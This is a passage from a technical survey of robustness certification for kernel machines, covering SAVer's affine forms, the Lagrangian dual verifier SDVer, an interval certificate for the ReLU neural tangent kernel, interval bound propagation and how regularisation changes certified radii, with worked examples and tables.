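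Affine forms track the shared dependence. An affine form is a centre plus multiples of noise variables εⱼ, one for each pixel, each ranging from −1 to 1. If x ranges from −c to c, it is written as cε, and x − x = cε − cε = 0. Sums and scalar multiples stay exact. A product isn't generally affine, so the verifier keeps the linear part and bounds the remainder. For example, x·x = c²ε² lies between 0 and c², so the verifier replaces it with c²/2 + (c²/2)ε′, where ε′ is a new noise variable.

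Ordinary affine arithmetic adds a new variable for every such remainder, so at least one per support vector. A reduced affine form has only one extra variable, whose coefficient is the sum of the sizes of all the remainders. The form's length therefore stays fixed, but the remainders can never cancel each other.

Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the gain with an SVM that has two inputs, four support vectors and a quadratic kernel. They ask whether the prediction at (5, 1) can change when each coordinate moves by up to 1. The true output ranges from about 0.9 to 2.3, so it can't. Intervals give [−9.23, 12.74] and prove nothing. Reduced affine forms give about [0.14, 3.25], which is enough for a proof. (The printed working has [0.20, 3.07], because it sets the squares of the noise variables to 1 when they can be anything from 0 to 1.)

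Affine forms do not always give tighter bounds than intervals. For the polynomial (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)², with both variables in [−1, 1], intervals give [−4, 16] and reduced affine forms give [−7, 15]. Ranzato and Zanella report the affine range as [−6, 14], which is too narrow because the polynomial equals 15 at (1, −1). The error comes from cancelling the two remainders, which the definition of a reduced affine form does not allow. SAVer computes both the interval and affine ranges and keeps their intersection.

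### Linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels

For a linear kernel, one can first combine the support vectors into a single weight vector w. Plain intervals are then exact, because each pixel appears only once in w·x + b. If the perturbation box stays within the pixel limits, the interval is w·x + b ± δ‖w‖₁, which yields the same ℓ∞ radius as the dual-norm formula. When the interval contains zero, the corner of the box that minimises or maximises the output is an actual adversarial example.

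Computing a polynomial kernel (⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + c)ᵈ requires an inner product, which is linear in the pixels, and then repeated multiplication. The Gaussian kernel requires a difference, a square and a sum over pixels, and then an exponential. Because a box lets each pixel move independently, intervals give the exact range of the squared distance to each support vector, provided no square is given a negative lower bound. The exponential is monotone, so the range of each kernel value is also exact. All the slack then comes from adding the terms, as it largely did in the gradient certificate. For an affine form, SAVer replaces the exponential with the line that has the smallest maximum error over the range, and adds that error to the remainder.

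Affine forms help in the earlier example of two nearly coincident training points with coefficients 10 and −9. If each kernel value can vary by v, intervals let the sum vary by 19v, although the true variation is close to v. With affine forms, the linear parts cancel correctly and only the remainders add up. For a smooth kernel, the remainders shrink with the square of δ, while the slack of intervals shrinks only in proportion to δ, so affine forms help most at small radii.

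With ten classes, SAVer also loses precision when it combines the SVMs' votes. Ranzato and Zanella's classifiers use one SVM for each of the 45 pairs of classes, and each SVM votes for one class. SAVer counts the minimum and maximum votes that each class could receive, and certifies the prediction if the winner's minimum exceeds every other class's maximum. This test can fail to certify a robust prediction even when every pairwise verdict is exact. In one of their examples with five classes, class 1 wins with three votes at both of two inputs, but the votes don't come from the same three SVMs. The count allows class 1 as few as two votes and class 5 as many as four, although class 5 never gets more than two. A classifier with one output per class avoids this problem, because one can directly bound the difference between the winning class's output and each other output.

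### How much SAVer certifies

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They left out misclassified test images, which for the Gaussian kernel on MNIST were about 3% of the total. The Gaussian kernel gave the highest certified percentages. Zanella (2019), in a short summary also titled *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, lists them for MNIST:

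| ℓ∞ perturbation size | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images certified | 99.83% | 99.19% | 93.58% | 82.21% | 67.76% | 48.02% | 16.38% |

The median certified radius is thus just under 0.08, which allows every pixel to change by about 20 grey levels at once. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so most of these images also have an ℓ2 certificate about as large as the averages that Hein and Andriushchenko reported for their kernel classifiers. The ℓ∞ ball also contains points at an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.4. Verifying each image took about 0.42 seconds, whatever the perturbation size.

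The experiments did not include attacks on the Gaussian classifier, so the fall from 94% to 16% could reflect either the classifier or the verifier. The same doubt applies to the finding that SVMs trained on more images were less provably robust, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. More training images usually mean more support vectors, and each one adds to the remainder, so the certified percentage could fall even if the true radii stayed the same.

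SAVer certified fewer images on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST at the same perturbation sizes, a result Ranzato and Zanella plot as a curve without listing percentages. The gap was also wide when the pixels in a frame around the image could take any value. The borders of MNIST images carry little information, while the clothes in Fashion-MNIST often reach the edge.

For a comparison with neural networks, they used the first 100 MNIST test images and previously published results for DeepPoly, a network verifier that also uses abstract interpretation. They read the network percentages off charts.

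| Model and verifier | Size 0.01 | Size 0.02 | Size 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM, SAVer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Degree-9 polynomial SVM, SAVer | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Adversarially trained sigmoid network, DeepPoly | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Normally trained network, DeepPoly | 95% | 50% | 10% |

The SVMs do better than even the adversarially trained network. However, each row of the table reflects both a model and its verifier, so a network that DeepPoly fails to certify may still be robust. Zanella accepts that a strict comparison isn't possible. Attacks provide separate evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked both kinds of model on several image datasets and found kernel machines consistently more robust than normally trained networks, by up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on multiclass tasks. This makes it more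 plausible that the SVMs' advantage is real, but it doesn't confirm the size of the advantage in the table. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work that found linear and Gaussian SVMs not robust, and their own favourable results for the Gaussian kernel depended on proper tuning.

### The Lagrangian dual bound

The remainders are where SAVer loses precision, and Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, tried to reduce this loss with a verifier called SDVer. They start from the exact problem for a two-class SVM. If ŷ is the predicted label, +1 or −1, the prediction is robust when

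p* = min ŷ·g(x′), over all x′ in the perturbation ball,

is positive. The problem is non-convex, so they compute a lower bound on p* instead.

They first write the SVM as a small network. For a polynomial kernel, the hidden layer computes z = Wx′ + c, with one entry for each support vector, and then a = h(z), where h raises each entry to the power d. The output is w·a + b. The Gaussian kernel needs two hidden layers, one to square the pixel differences and one to add up the squares and apply the exponential. The dual method then treats x′, z and a as if they were independent, and charges a price for breaking the equations that link them:

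L(μ, λ) = min { ŷ(w·a + b) + μ·(z − Wx′ − c) + λ·(a − h(z)) }.

Here x′ ranges over the ball, and z and a over intervals computed in advance. The entries of the multiplier vectors μ and λ may have any sign.

L(μ, λ) is a lower bound on p* for any choice of multipliers. At the worst input in the ball, with its true values of z and a, both brackets are zero, so the expression equals p*. L(μ, λ) is the minimum of that expression over a set that includes this point, so it can't be larger than p*. A positive L therefore proves robustness, even if the search for good multipliers stopped early.

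To illustrate the effect of the multipliers, x − x can be written as a₁ − a₂ with a₁ = x and a₂ = x, where all three variables lie in [−c, c]. With both multipliers at zero, the minimum is −2c, the same as with intervals. Adding 1·(x − a₁) and −1·(x − a₂) reduces the expression to 0, the correct answer. SDVer likewise starts with all multipliers at zero, where L is the interval bound, and improves the bound from there.

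For fixed multipliers, the minimization splits into small problems that are easy to solve. The parts in x′ and a are linear, so each coordinate takes the value at one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Each entry of z gives a one-variable problem, min μₖz − λₖh(z) over an interval. SDVer improves the multipliers with a subgradient method, which adjusts each one according to how far its equation is from holding at the current minimum. It stops as soon as L is positive.

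At the best multipliers, L equals the minimum of a convex problem that replaces each curve a = h(z) with its convex hull. An affine form encloses the curve in a strip between two parallel lines. The strip always contains the hull, so for these kernels a fully converged dual bound is at least as good as SAVer's on any two-class SVM. The dual bound is slower to compute, though. Liu and colleagues allowed up to about ten million iterations on a GPU and accept that their method has no advantage in running time.

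Their experiments fit this account. They compared SAVer and SDVer on four two-class problems: 0 against 1 and 4 against 9 from MNIST, and ankle boots against bags and shirts against coats from Fashion-MNIST. With linear kernels, where SAVer is exact, the results were identical. With polynomial kernels, SDVer certified the same share of images or slightly more. With the Gaussian kernel, it certified more in all four problems, and they call the gain significant on the two MNIST problems. They show the gains only in plots, without counts. Each comparison used the first 100 test images, so a difference of one percentage point is a single image. They left SVMs with more than two classes to future work.

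### Later work, and what the NTK would require

Neither method has an obvious successor. SAVer was the only SVM verifier Urban and Miné knew of in 2021, and the only one SDVer was compared with in 2023. In *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs*, Pal, Ranzato and colleagues (2022) moved on to measuring which inputs an SVM depends on and whether it treats similar individuals alike. Yadav and colleagues use attacks to measure robustness in their comparison, and their review of earlier work on kernel machines mentions neither verifier.

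None of these verification papers takes up the NTK. Chen and colleagues did use plain intervals for the two-layer ReLU NTK, but affine forms and the dual bound would need some further steps. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) depends on two quantities that both change with x, the length of x and its angle θᵢ to the training point, while the one-variable problems in SDVer allow only one. If there is no bias, dividing g by ‖x‖ removes the difficulty without affecting the sign:

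g(x)/‖x‖ = Σᵢ αᵢ (‖xᵢ‖/2πd) h(θᵢ), with the same h as in the NTK's gradient formula.

Each term is now a function of one cosine, which is linear in the direction x/‖x‖. SDVer would need an extra first layer that rescales the input to length 1, with a multiplier for that constraint. SAVer would need affine enclosures for the length, the division and h. For deeper fully connected ReLU networks, only the function h changes.

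Enclosing h is the hard part because h has a kink at θ = 0, where its slope with respect to cos θ is infinite. If the ball contains inputs that point in the same direction as a training point, the best straight-line approximation to h has an error of about φ/8, where φ is the largest angle between that training point and any input in the ball. This error shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so for such terms affine forms lose their main advantage over intervals. Splitting the ball into smaller boxes, as branch-and-bound methods for Gaussian processes do, would reduce the error but multiply the computation.

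The number and size of the coefficients also matter. Unlike an SVM, KRR and the minimum-norm interpolant generally keep every training point, so on MNIST they have 60,000 terms. Both verifiers sum the approximation errors of these terms, weighted by |αᵢ|, so if an interpolant has large coefficients of both signs, either verifier could fail to certify anything except at very small radii.

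## An interval certificate for the ReLU neural tangent kernel

Chen and colleagues applied plain interval arithmetic to the two-layer ReLU NTK. They bound each kernel value over the perturbation ball, multiply it by its coefficient and add the results. The certificate describes an infinitely wide network only if training that network produces the kernel machine. Earlier results had shown this for squared error without a penalty, so Chen and colleagues first extended the correspondence to SVMs and other penalised models.

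### How a penalised network follows an SVM

Suppose gradient descent with an infinitesimal step trains an SVM on the objective ½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)). Call a training point active while yᵢ g(xᵢ) < 1. The hinge loss has slope −yᵢ at active points and slope zero elsewhere, so β moves at the rate −β + C Σ yᵢ Φ(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the active points. Taking the inner product with Φ(x) gives the rate at which the output changes:

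dg(x)/dt = −g(x) + C Σ_active yᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The first term shrinks the output towards zero. Each active point pushes the output towards its own label, more strongly at inputs similar to it.

Now take a network of any depth with output f(x) = ⟨v, a(x)⟩, where a(x) holds the activations of the last hidden layer and v the output weights. Train every layer on the same hinge loss, but penalise only the last layer, with ½‖v‖². By the chain rule, the hinge loss contributes the same sum as before, with the network's current tangent kernel Θₜ in place of K. The penalty moves v at the rate −v, which changes the output at the rate −⟨v, a(x)⟩ = −f(x). A penalty on one layer is enough because the output is linear in that layer's weights. The network therefore follows

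df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C Σ_active yᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ).

If Θₜ stays at its initial value and both models start from the same output, the two equations are identical, and the network and the SVM reach the same solution. If only the last layer trains, the same argument gives an SVM with the NNGP kernel.

Setting the rate of change to zero gives the form of the trained model. Chen and colleagues assume that the set of active points eventually stops changing, which gives every remaining support vector the coefficient Cyᵢ. This coefficient is correct for points strictly below the threshold but generally not for points exactly on it, because gradient descent keeps switching the terms for those points on and off.

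The derivation does not depend on the hinge loss. For a loss ℓ(z, y) with slope ℓ′ in the output z, and a penalty of strength λ, the output obeys

df(x)/dt = −λf(x) − Σᵢ ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) Θ(x, xᵢ),

and at rest the coefficients are αᵢ = −ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)/λ. Chen and colleagues list the resulting correspondences.

| Loss | Penalty | Equivalent kernel machine |
|---|---|---|
| (y − z)² | none | Kernel regression (already known) |
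| max(0, 1 − yz) | λ → 0 | Hard-margin SVM, which allows no point below the threshold |
| max(0, 1 − yz) | λ > 0 | Soft-margin SVM, with C = 1/λ |
| max(0, 1 − yz)² | λ > 0 | SVM with squared hinge loss |
| max(0, \|y − z\| − ε) | λ > 0 | Support vector regression |
| (y − z)² | λ > 0 | KRR |
| log(1 + exp(−yz)) | λ > 0 | Logistic regression with a norm penalty |

The slopes of the hinge and logistic losses never exceed 1 in absolute value, so no coefficient can exceed 1/λ. The slope of the squared error has no such limit, and the coefficients it produces are proportional to the remaining errors on the training labels.

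### Does the kernel stay constant?

The equivalence requires a constant kernel, and the argument that the kernel is constant has a gap. Chen and colleagues rely on a result by Liu and colleagues that applies while the weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values as the width grows, but the penalty moves the output weights further than that.

In the NTK parameterisation, the two-layer network has m output weights vⱼ of order 1. The penalty produces the full −f(x) term only if it acts on the vⱼ themselves. A penalty on the scaled weights vⱼ/√m, as in the paper, contributes only −f(x)/m when the vⱼ are the trained parameters. Penalising the vⱼ directly makes the initial value of each one decay as exp(−t), so the whole vector moves a distance of order √m. The hidden weights' share of the NTK is proportional to the squares of the vⱼ, so it decays as exp(−2t). After long enough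 training, the network would be an SVM with the NNGP kernel rather than the NTK.

Penalising the squared distance of all the weights from their initial values avoids this problem. In the linearised network, β is the displacement of the weights from those values, so this penalty is the same as the SVM's. It also keeps the weights close to where they started. The certificate is valid for the kernel machine however the network is trained, but it describes a network only if that network was trained with this distance penalty, or with a last-layer penalty too weak to shrink the output weights much before training stopped.

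The paper's experiment probably falls in the weak-penalty case. Chen and colleagues trained an NTK SVM and three-layer ReLU networks of widths 900 and 10,000 on 128 MNIST images of zeros and ones, with λ = 0.001 and the hinge loss averaged over the images. The networks' outputs moved together with the SVM's throughout training, and the wider network matched the SVM more closely. They repeated the comparison with the wider network on all 12,665 training images of the two digits, in batches of 64.

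Other researchers have since used the equivalence to certify networks against poisoned training data. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies it to perturbed training features. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) give an exact certificate for flipped labels. Flipping labels does not change the kernel values. They replace the fitting problem with its optimality conditions and give each label a binary variable, which produces a mixed-integer linear program without any relaxation. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) builds on the same equivalence and notes that it is exact only at infinite width. Perturbing a test input changes the kernel values non-linearly, so Chen and colleagues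 compute bounds instead of an exact answer.

### From the perturbation ball to a bound on the output

Let x₀ be the test input, with g(x₀) > 0, and let x be any input in the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ around it. Each of the d coordinates moves by at most δ, so x is at most r = √d·δ from x₀ in Euclidean distance. The triangle inequality then bounds the norm of x:

max(‖x₀‖ − r, 0) ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ ‖x₀‖ + r.

For a training point xᵢ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the inner product:

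⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ − r‖xᵢ‖ ≤ ⟨x, xᵢ⟩ ≤ ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ + r‖xᵢ‖.

The cosine u is the inner product divided by ‖x‖‖xᵢ‖. Chen and colleagues get its lower bound by dividing the lowest inner product by the largest norm, or by the smallest norm if that inner product is negative. They get the upper bound by dividing the highest inner product by the smallest norm, or by the largest norm if that inner product is negative. They cap the upper bound at 1, and the lower bound similarly needs a floor of −1.

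The kernel is Θ(x, xᵢ) = (‖x‖‖xᵢ‖/2πd)·h(u), where

h(u) = 2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)

is the function h from the gradient formula, written in terms of the cosine. It starts at 0 for u = −1, dips to about −0.43 near u = −0.79, and then rises through 1 at u = 0 to 2π at u = 1. On any interval of u, the maximum of h is therefore at an endpoint, and the minimum is at an endpoint or at the bottom of the dip. Images with non-negative pixels have non-negative cosines, so at small δ the interval stays to the right of the dip and the endpoints suffice.

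Multiplying the bounds on h(u) by the bounds on ‖x‖ gives an interval [Θᴸ, Θᵁ] for each kernel value. The lower end combines the lowest h with the smallest norm, or with the largest norm if h is negative, and the upper end works the other way round. Theorem 4.2 then takes the lower end wherever the coefficient is positive and the upper end wherever it is negative:

g(x) ≥ Σ_{αᵢ>0} αᵢ Θᴸ(x, xᵢ) + Σ_{αᵢ<0} αᵢ Θᵁ(x, xᵢ).

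If the right-hand side is positive, no input in the ball changes the prediction. For a test input with g(x₀) < 0, the corresponding upper bound must be negative. Increasing δ widens every interval and can only loosen the bound, so a binary search finds the largest δ for which the certificate holds.

Checking each trial value of δ takes one pass over the training points, whereas the gradient bound for Gaussian kernels sums over all pairs of them. The method uses no derivatives, so the kink in the NTK doesn't invalidate it.

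For small δ, one can see what determines the certified radius. If a training image lies at between 60° and 90° to the test image, its kernel value can vary by a fraction of about c·r/‖x₀‖ under these bounds, with c between 3.4 and 4.1. When most of the training images are in that range, the certified radius is roughly

δ ≈ (‖x₀‖/√d) · g(x₀) / (c Σᵢ |αᵢ| Θ(x₀, xᵢ)).

The denominator sums the absolute values of the terms of g(x₀), so the more those terms cancel in g(x₀), the smaller the certified radius, regardless of the true radius.

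### A worked example with two training points

In an example with d = 2, the training points are (√2, 0) and (0, √2), with coefficients 1 and −1, and the test input is x₀ = (√2, 0). An SVM with C = 1 would fit these coefficients. The kernel value is 1 between x₀ and the first training point, which is identical to it, and 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 between x₀ and the second, which is orthogonal to it, so g(x₀) ≈ 0.841.

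At δ = 0.1, r is 0.141 and ‖x‖ lies between 1.27 and 1.56. The remaining steps give these intervals:

| | Training point (√2, 0), coefficient 1 | Training point (0, √2), coefficient −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 1.8 to 2.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Cosine u | 0.818 to 1 | −0.111 to 0.111 |
| h(u) | 4.71 to 6.28 | 0.67 to 1.37 |
| Kernel value | 0.675 to 1.100 | 0.096 to 0.239 |

The lower bound on g is 0.675 − 0.239 = 0.436, which is positive, so the prediction is safe at δ = 0.1. The bound reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.24, the certified radius.

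By symmetry, g is zero where the two coordinates are equal. The nearest such point in the ℓ∞ norm is (0.71, 0.71), so the true radius is √2/2, or about 0.71, nearly three times the certified radius. At δ = 0.1, the minimum of g over the ball is about 0.73, at the corner (1.31, 0.1). The output falls by 0.11, while the certificate allows for a fall of 0.41.

### Where the slack comes from

The proof uses only the fact that x is within Euclidean distance √d·δ of x₀. It therefore certifies the whole ℓ2 ball of that radius, which contains the ℓ∞ ball and touches it only at the corners. For 784-pixel images, a certified ℓ∞ radius of δ also gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 28δ. But covering perturbations outside the ℓ∞ ball, such as a large change to a single pixel, can make the certified ℓ∞ radius smaller than necessary. This doesn't happen for a linear classifier with equal weights on every pixel,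 since the worst ℓ2 perturbation points to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. If the classifier uses a single pixel, the certified ℓ∞ radius is too small by a factor of √d.

The inner-product step is easy to tighten. Over the ℓ∞ ball, ⟨x, xᵢ⟩ differs from ⟨x₀, xᵢ⟩ by at most δ‖xᵢ‖₁, which is never more than √d·δ‖xᵢ‖. For a digit image with a fifth of its pixels equally bright and the rest zero, the interval becomes less than half as wide. In the two-point example, this change alone raises the lower bound at δ = 0.1 from 0.44 to 0.48 and the certified radius from 0.24 to 0.28. With this change, the certificate holds only for the ℓ∞ ball.

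Most of the slack in the example comes from bounding the norm and the inner product separately. The lowest cosine in the table, 0.818, combines the lowest inner product with the largest norm, although no single input has both. It corresponds to a 35° rotation from the matching training point, but no input within the ℓ2 ball is rotated by more than 5.7°, since the largest angle φ satisfies sin φ = r/‖x₀‖.

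Dividing g by ‖x‖ lets one use this angle directly, as in the adaptation of SVM verifiers to the NTK. The quotient is a weighted sum of h at the angles between x and the training points, and each angle lies within φ of its value at x₀. In the example, the same input is the worst case for both training points, so the termwise bound is exact. It stays positive until φ = 45°, or δ = 0.71, which is the true radius.

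This version never certifies less than Chen and colleagues' bound and takes no more computation. For small δ, a term's interval, relative to the term's value, is about 2.4 times narrower when the training image is at 60° to the test image and 1.3 times narrower at 90°. But with thousands of training images, the bound still adds up worst cases that no single perturbation can cause all at once.

### Interval bound propagation and width

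Chen and colleagues compared their certificate with interval bound propagation (IBP) on finite networks. IBP gives each unit an interval with centre μ and half-width s, where s is δ for every input pixel. A linear layer with weights W and bias b changes the centre to Wμ + b and the half-width to |W|s, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP applies each ReLU to both ends of the interval. It certifies the prediction of a two-class network if the final interval doesn't contain zero.

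The absolute values make IBP loose because they ignore cancellation between hidden units, which removes almost all of the change in the output of a wide random network. The output is a sum of m terms of order 1/√m. When the input moves, these terms change with random signs, so the total change stays of order 1 as m grows. IBP adds the magnitudes of the changes, so its bound grows as √m. For the two-layer network in the NTK parameterisation, the output interval has an average half-width of √(md)·δ/π at initialisation, which is about 8,900δ with 784 pixels and a million hidden units.

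IBP stops certifying once this half-width reaches the size of the output, which doesn't grow with m. The certified radius therefore shrinks as 1/√m. Chen and colleagues derived this rate for random weights. Training in the kernel regime hardly changes it, because each weight moves by only about 1/√m.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures the looseness of IBP as the ratio of the exact output interval's width to the IBP interval's width. Its result for random two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units implies a ratio of about √(π/m) for small perturbations. The IBP interval is then about 18 times as wide as the exact one with 1,000 hidden units, and about 560 times as wide with a million.

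Depth makes this worse. For deep linear networks at random initialisation, Mao and colleagues proved that the ratio falls exponentially with the number of layers, and they observed the same trend in ReLU networks. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) attributes the growth of the bounds to the "wrapping effect", known from the study of dynamical systems. Each layer rotates and stretches the set of possible values, and IBP encloses the result in a larger axis-aligned box, which becomes the input to the next layer. The bounds can therefore grow exponentially with depth even when the exact range doesn't grow.

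### Certified radii on MNIST

Chen and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of four widths to tell zeros from ones on MNIST and certified them with IBP. For the infinitely wide case, they applied their own certificate to the NTK SVM. All the models had 99.95% test accuracy. The radii below are in the ℓ∞ norm, averaged over the correctly classified test images and five runs.

| Hidden units m | Method | Certified radius | Radius × √m |
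|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | IBP | 0.00727 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | IBP | 0.00294 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | IBP | 0.00097 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | IBP | 0.00031 | 0.31 |
| Infinite (SVM) | Kernel intervals | 0.00797 | – |

The last column levels off, as the 1/√m rate predicts. If the networks approach the SVM, their true radii cannot shrink towards zero, so the decline in the IBP rows reflects the method rather than any fragility of wide networks. Chen and colleagues bound the difference between the outputs of the network and the kernel machine by a term of order ln m/√m, so a very wide network computes nearly the same function as the SVM. The kernel certificate proves that the SVM's output keeps its sign over balls with an average radius of 0.008. The network with a million units should thus have true radii of at least about that size, roughly 26 times what IBP certifies.

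The table is also weak evidence on whether width improves robustness. The values for 1,000 units and for infinite width are close, but they come from two loose methods that lose precision for different reasons. If the trend in the IBP rows continues to smaller networks, a network with 100 units would probably get a larger certified radius than the SVM. Sabanayagam and colleagues object more generally that certificates that underestimate robustness do so by different amounts for different models, so comparing their values is unreliable.

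IBP can still be useful for wide networks. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained to have small IBP bounds become much easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, the ratio of exact to IBP interval width was 0.007 for a network trained on PGD attacks and 0.977 for one trained with IBP. Widening IBP-trained networks usually increased the share of images that could be certified. IBP training tightens the bounds by aligning the signs of the weights, which leaves little cancellation for IBP to miss, but it also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In the kernel regime, the weights barely move and nearly all keep their initial signs, so training cannot tighten the bounds this way.

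### How large is 0.008?

How much change the SVM's radius allows depends on the pixel scale, which Chen and colleagues do not state. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.008 lets every pixel change by up to two grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. If they also standardised the images by dividing by the standard deviation of MNIST's pixels, about 0.31, the same radius allows a change of only 0.6 of a grey level.

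On either scale, the SVM's average radius is small for MNIST, where perturbation sizes of 0.1 and 0.3 are usual for pixels between 0 and 1. Mao and colleagues report that a network trained with IBP to classify all ten digits is accurate and certifiably robust on 98.1% of test images at size 0.1 and on 93.3% at size 0.3. The SVM's average radius is at best about a twelfth of 0.1, on the much easier task of separating zeros from ones.

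The Gaussian-kernel SVMs that Ranzato and Zanella verified are a closer comparison, since they were also not trained for robustness. Their median certified radius was just under 0.08 for all ten digits, about ten times the NTK SVM's average. At least part of the difference could come from the verifier, SAVer, which keeps some of the cancellation between support vectors and bounds the ℓ∞ ball without enlarging it to an ℓ2 ball. The NTK SVM does better in the ℓ2 norm. If pixels run from 0 to 1, its average certified radius is 28 × 0.008, or 0.22, about four times the largest average that Hein and Andriushchenko obtained for Gaussian-kernel classifiers on ten digits. Chen and colleagues did not attack the SVM, so there is no upper bound on its true radius to compare with the certified 0.008.

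## Ranking kernel models by their certified radius

Chen and colleagues also used their interval certificate to compare fits of the same kernel. They fitted the two-layer ReLU NTK to the MNIST zeros and ones with KRR at eight values of λ and with an SVM, and computed a certified ℓ∞ radius for each fit.

| Model | λ | Test accuracy | Certified radius | Relative to λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRR | 0 | 99.95% | 0.0000330 | 1 |
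| KRR | 0.001 | 99.95% | 0.0000376 | 1.14 |
| KRR | 0.01 | 99.95% | 0.0000651 | 1.97 |
| KRR | 0.1 | 99.95% | 0.000223 | 6.75 |
| KRR | 1 | 99.95% | 0.001005 | 30.43 |
| KRR | 10 | 99.91% | 0.00518 | 156.90 |
| KRR | 100 | 99.86% | 0.0205 | 619.50 |
| KRR | 1000 | 99.76% | 0.0261 | 790.06 |
| SVM | 0.064 | 99.95% | 0.00805 | 243.91 |

The first row is the minimum-norm interpolant. With 2,115 test images, an accuracy of 99.95% means one error and 99.76% means five. The SVM's radius equals the average that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere for 100 randomly selected test images, so the KRR radii are probably also averages over 100 images.

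Chen and colleagues conclude that the regularised models are "intrinsically more robust" than kernel regression without a penalty, and that the SVM is much more robust than KRR with a similar λ. They find this unsurprising, given the known links between regularisation and robust learning.

Their conclusion is about true radii, but the table contains only lower bounds. The certified radius is the true radius multiplied by the fraction of it that the certificate proves. A 790-fold increase could come from either factor, and the table doesn't show which.

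The smallest values in the table also have little practical meaning. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adjacent grey levels in an 8-bit image differ by 0.0039. Every KRR fit with λ up to 1 has an average certified radius below 0.0039, so a ball with that average radius around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image.

### One function with two certified radii

A simple example shows how much tightness alone can change a certified radius. In one dimension, the linear kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′. With two training points at 1 and coefficients 100 and −99, the kernel machine is f(x) = 100x − 99x. With one training point at 1 and a coefficient of 1, it is f(x) = x. These are the same function, which changes sign at 0, so its true radius at x = 1 is 1.

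Now bound each term separately, as the interval certificate does. For x between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, the smallest value of 100x is 100(1 − δ) and the largest value of 99x is 99(1 + δ). The lower bound on f is therefore

100(1 − δ) − 99(1 + δ) = 1 − 199δ,

which is positive only when δ is below 1/199, or about 0.005. With the single-term formula, the lower bound is 1 − δ, and the certified radius is 1.

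The two models agree on every input, so they have the same accuracy and every attack affects them identically, but their certified radii differ by a factor of 199. With coefficients of 395.5 and −394.5, the factor would be 790.

The same thing happens with other kinds of certificates. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an input many times and returns the classifier's most frequent prediction. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares two valid ℓ2 radii for this method. The first depends only on the probability p₁ of the most frequent class and equals σΦ⁻¹(p₁), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The second also uses the probability p₂ of the runner-up and equals (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is never smaller. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, the first radius is 0.25σ and the second is 0.77σ. When p₁ is below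 a half, the first formula is negative and certifies no radius, but the second can still be positive.

Chen and colleagues recognised the problem in their width experiment, where they blamed IBP for the radii shrinking as networks widened. They did not consider whether their kernel certificate, which also ignores cancellation, could similarly explain the rise in the KRR radii.

### How λ changes the coefficients

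The KRR coefficients satisfy (**K** + λI)α = y, and **K**α is the vector of outputs on the training points. Rearranging gives

αᵢ = (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))/λ.

Each coefficient is the remaining error on that training point, divided by λ. (In Chen and colleagues' convention, λ is twice the λ in these formulas.)

If xᵢ has the label +1 and the output at xᵢ is 0.9, the coefficient is positive. If the output is 1.1, the squared error is the same but the coefficient is negative, so this training point pushes nearby outputs away from its own label. When λ is small, the fit passes close to every label and overshoots some of them, which gives coefficients of both signs within each class. Dividing by a small λ can also make the coefficients large. At λ = 0 the formula becomes 0/0, and the coefficients are instead those of the interpolant, **K**⁻¹y.

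As λ grows, the penalty shrinks the outputs towards zero. The error on each training point then approaches its label, and αᵢ approaches yᵢ/λ. The coefficients therefore approach the same magnitude, each with the sign of its own label, so training points in the same class no longer offset each other. The prediction becomes the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the sum is the total similarity to the positive class minus that to the negative class.

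Shrinking the coefficients does not by itself improve the certificate. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number scales the output and every term's interval by that number, so the bound reaches zero at the same δ. The sign of g is also unchanged, so the true radius stays the same.

For instance, suppose two training points have opposite labels, with K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1 and K(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ε. The KRR coefficients are 1/(ε + λ) and −1/(ε + λ). With ε = 0.001, raising λ from 0 to 1 makes them about a thousand times smaller, but neither the certified radius nor the true radius changes at any input, because the certificate depends on the relative size and sign of the coefficients.

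### A KRR model whose true radius never changes

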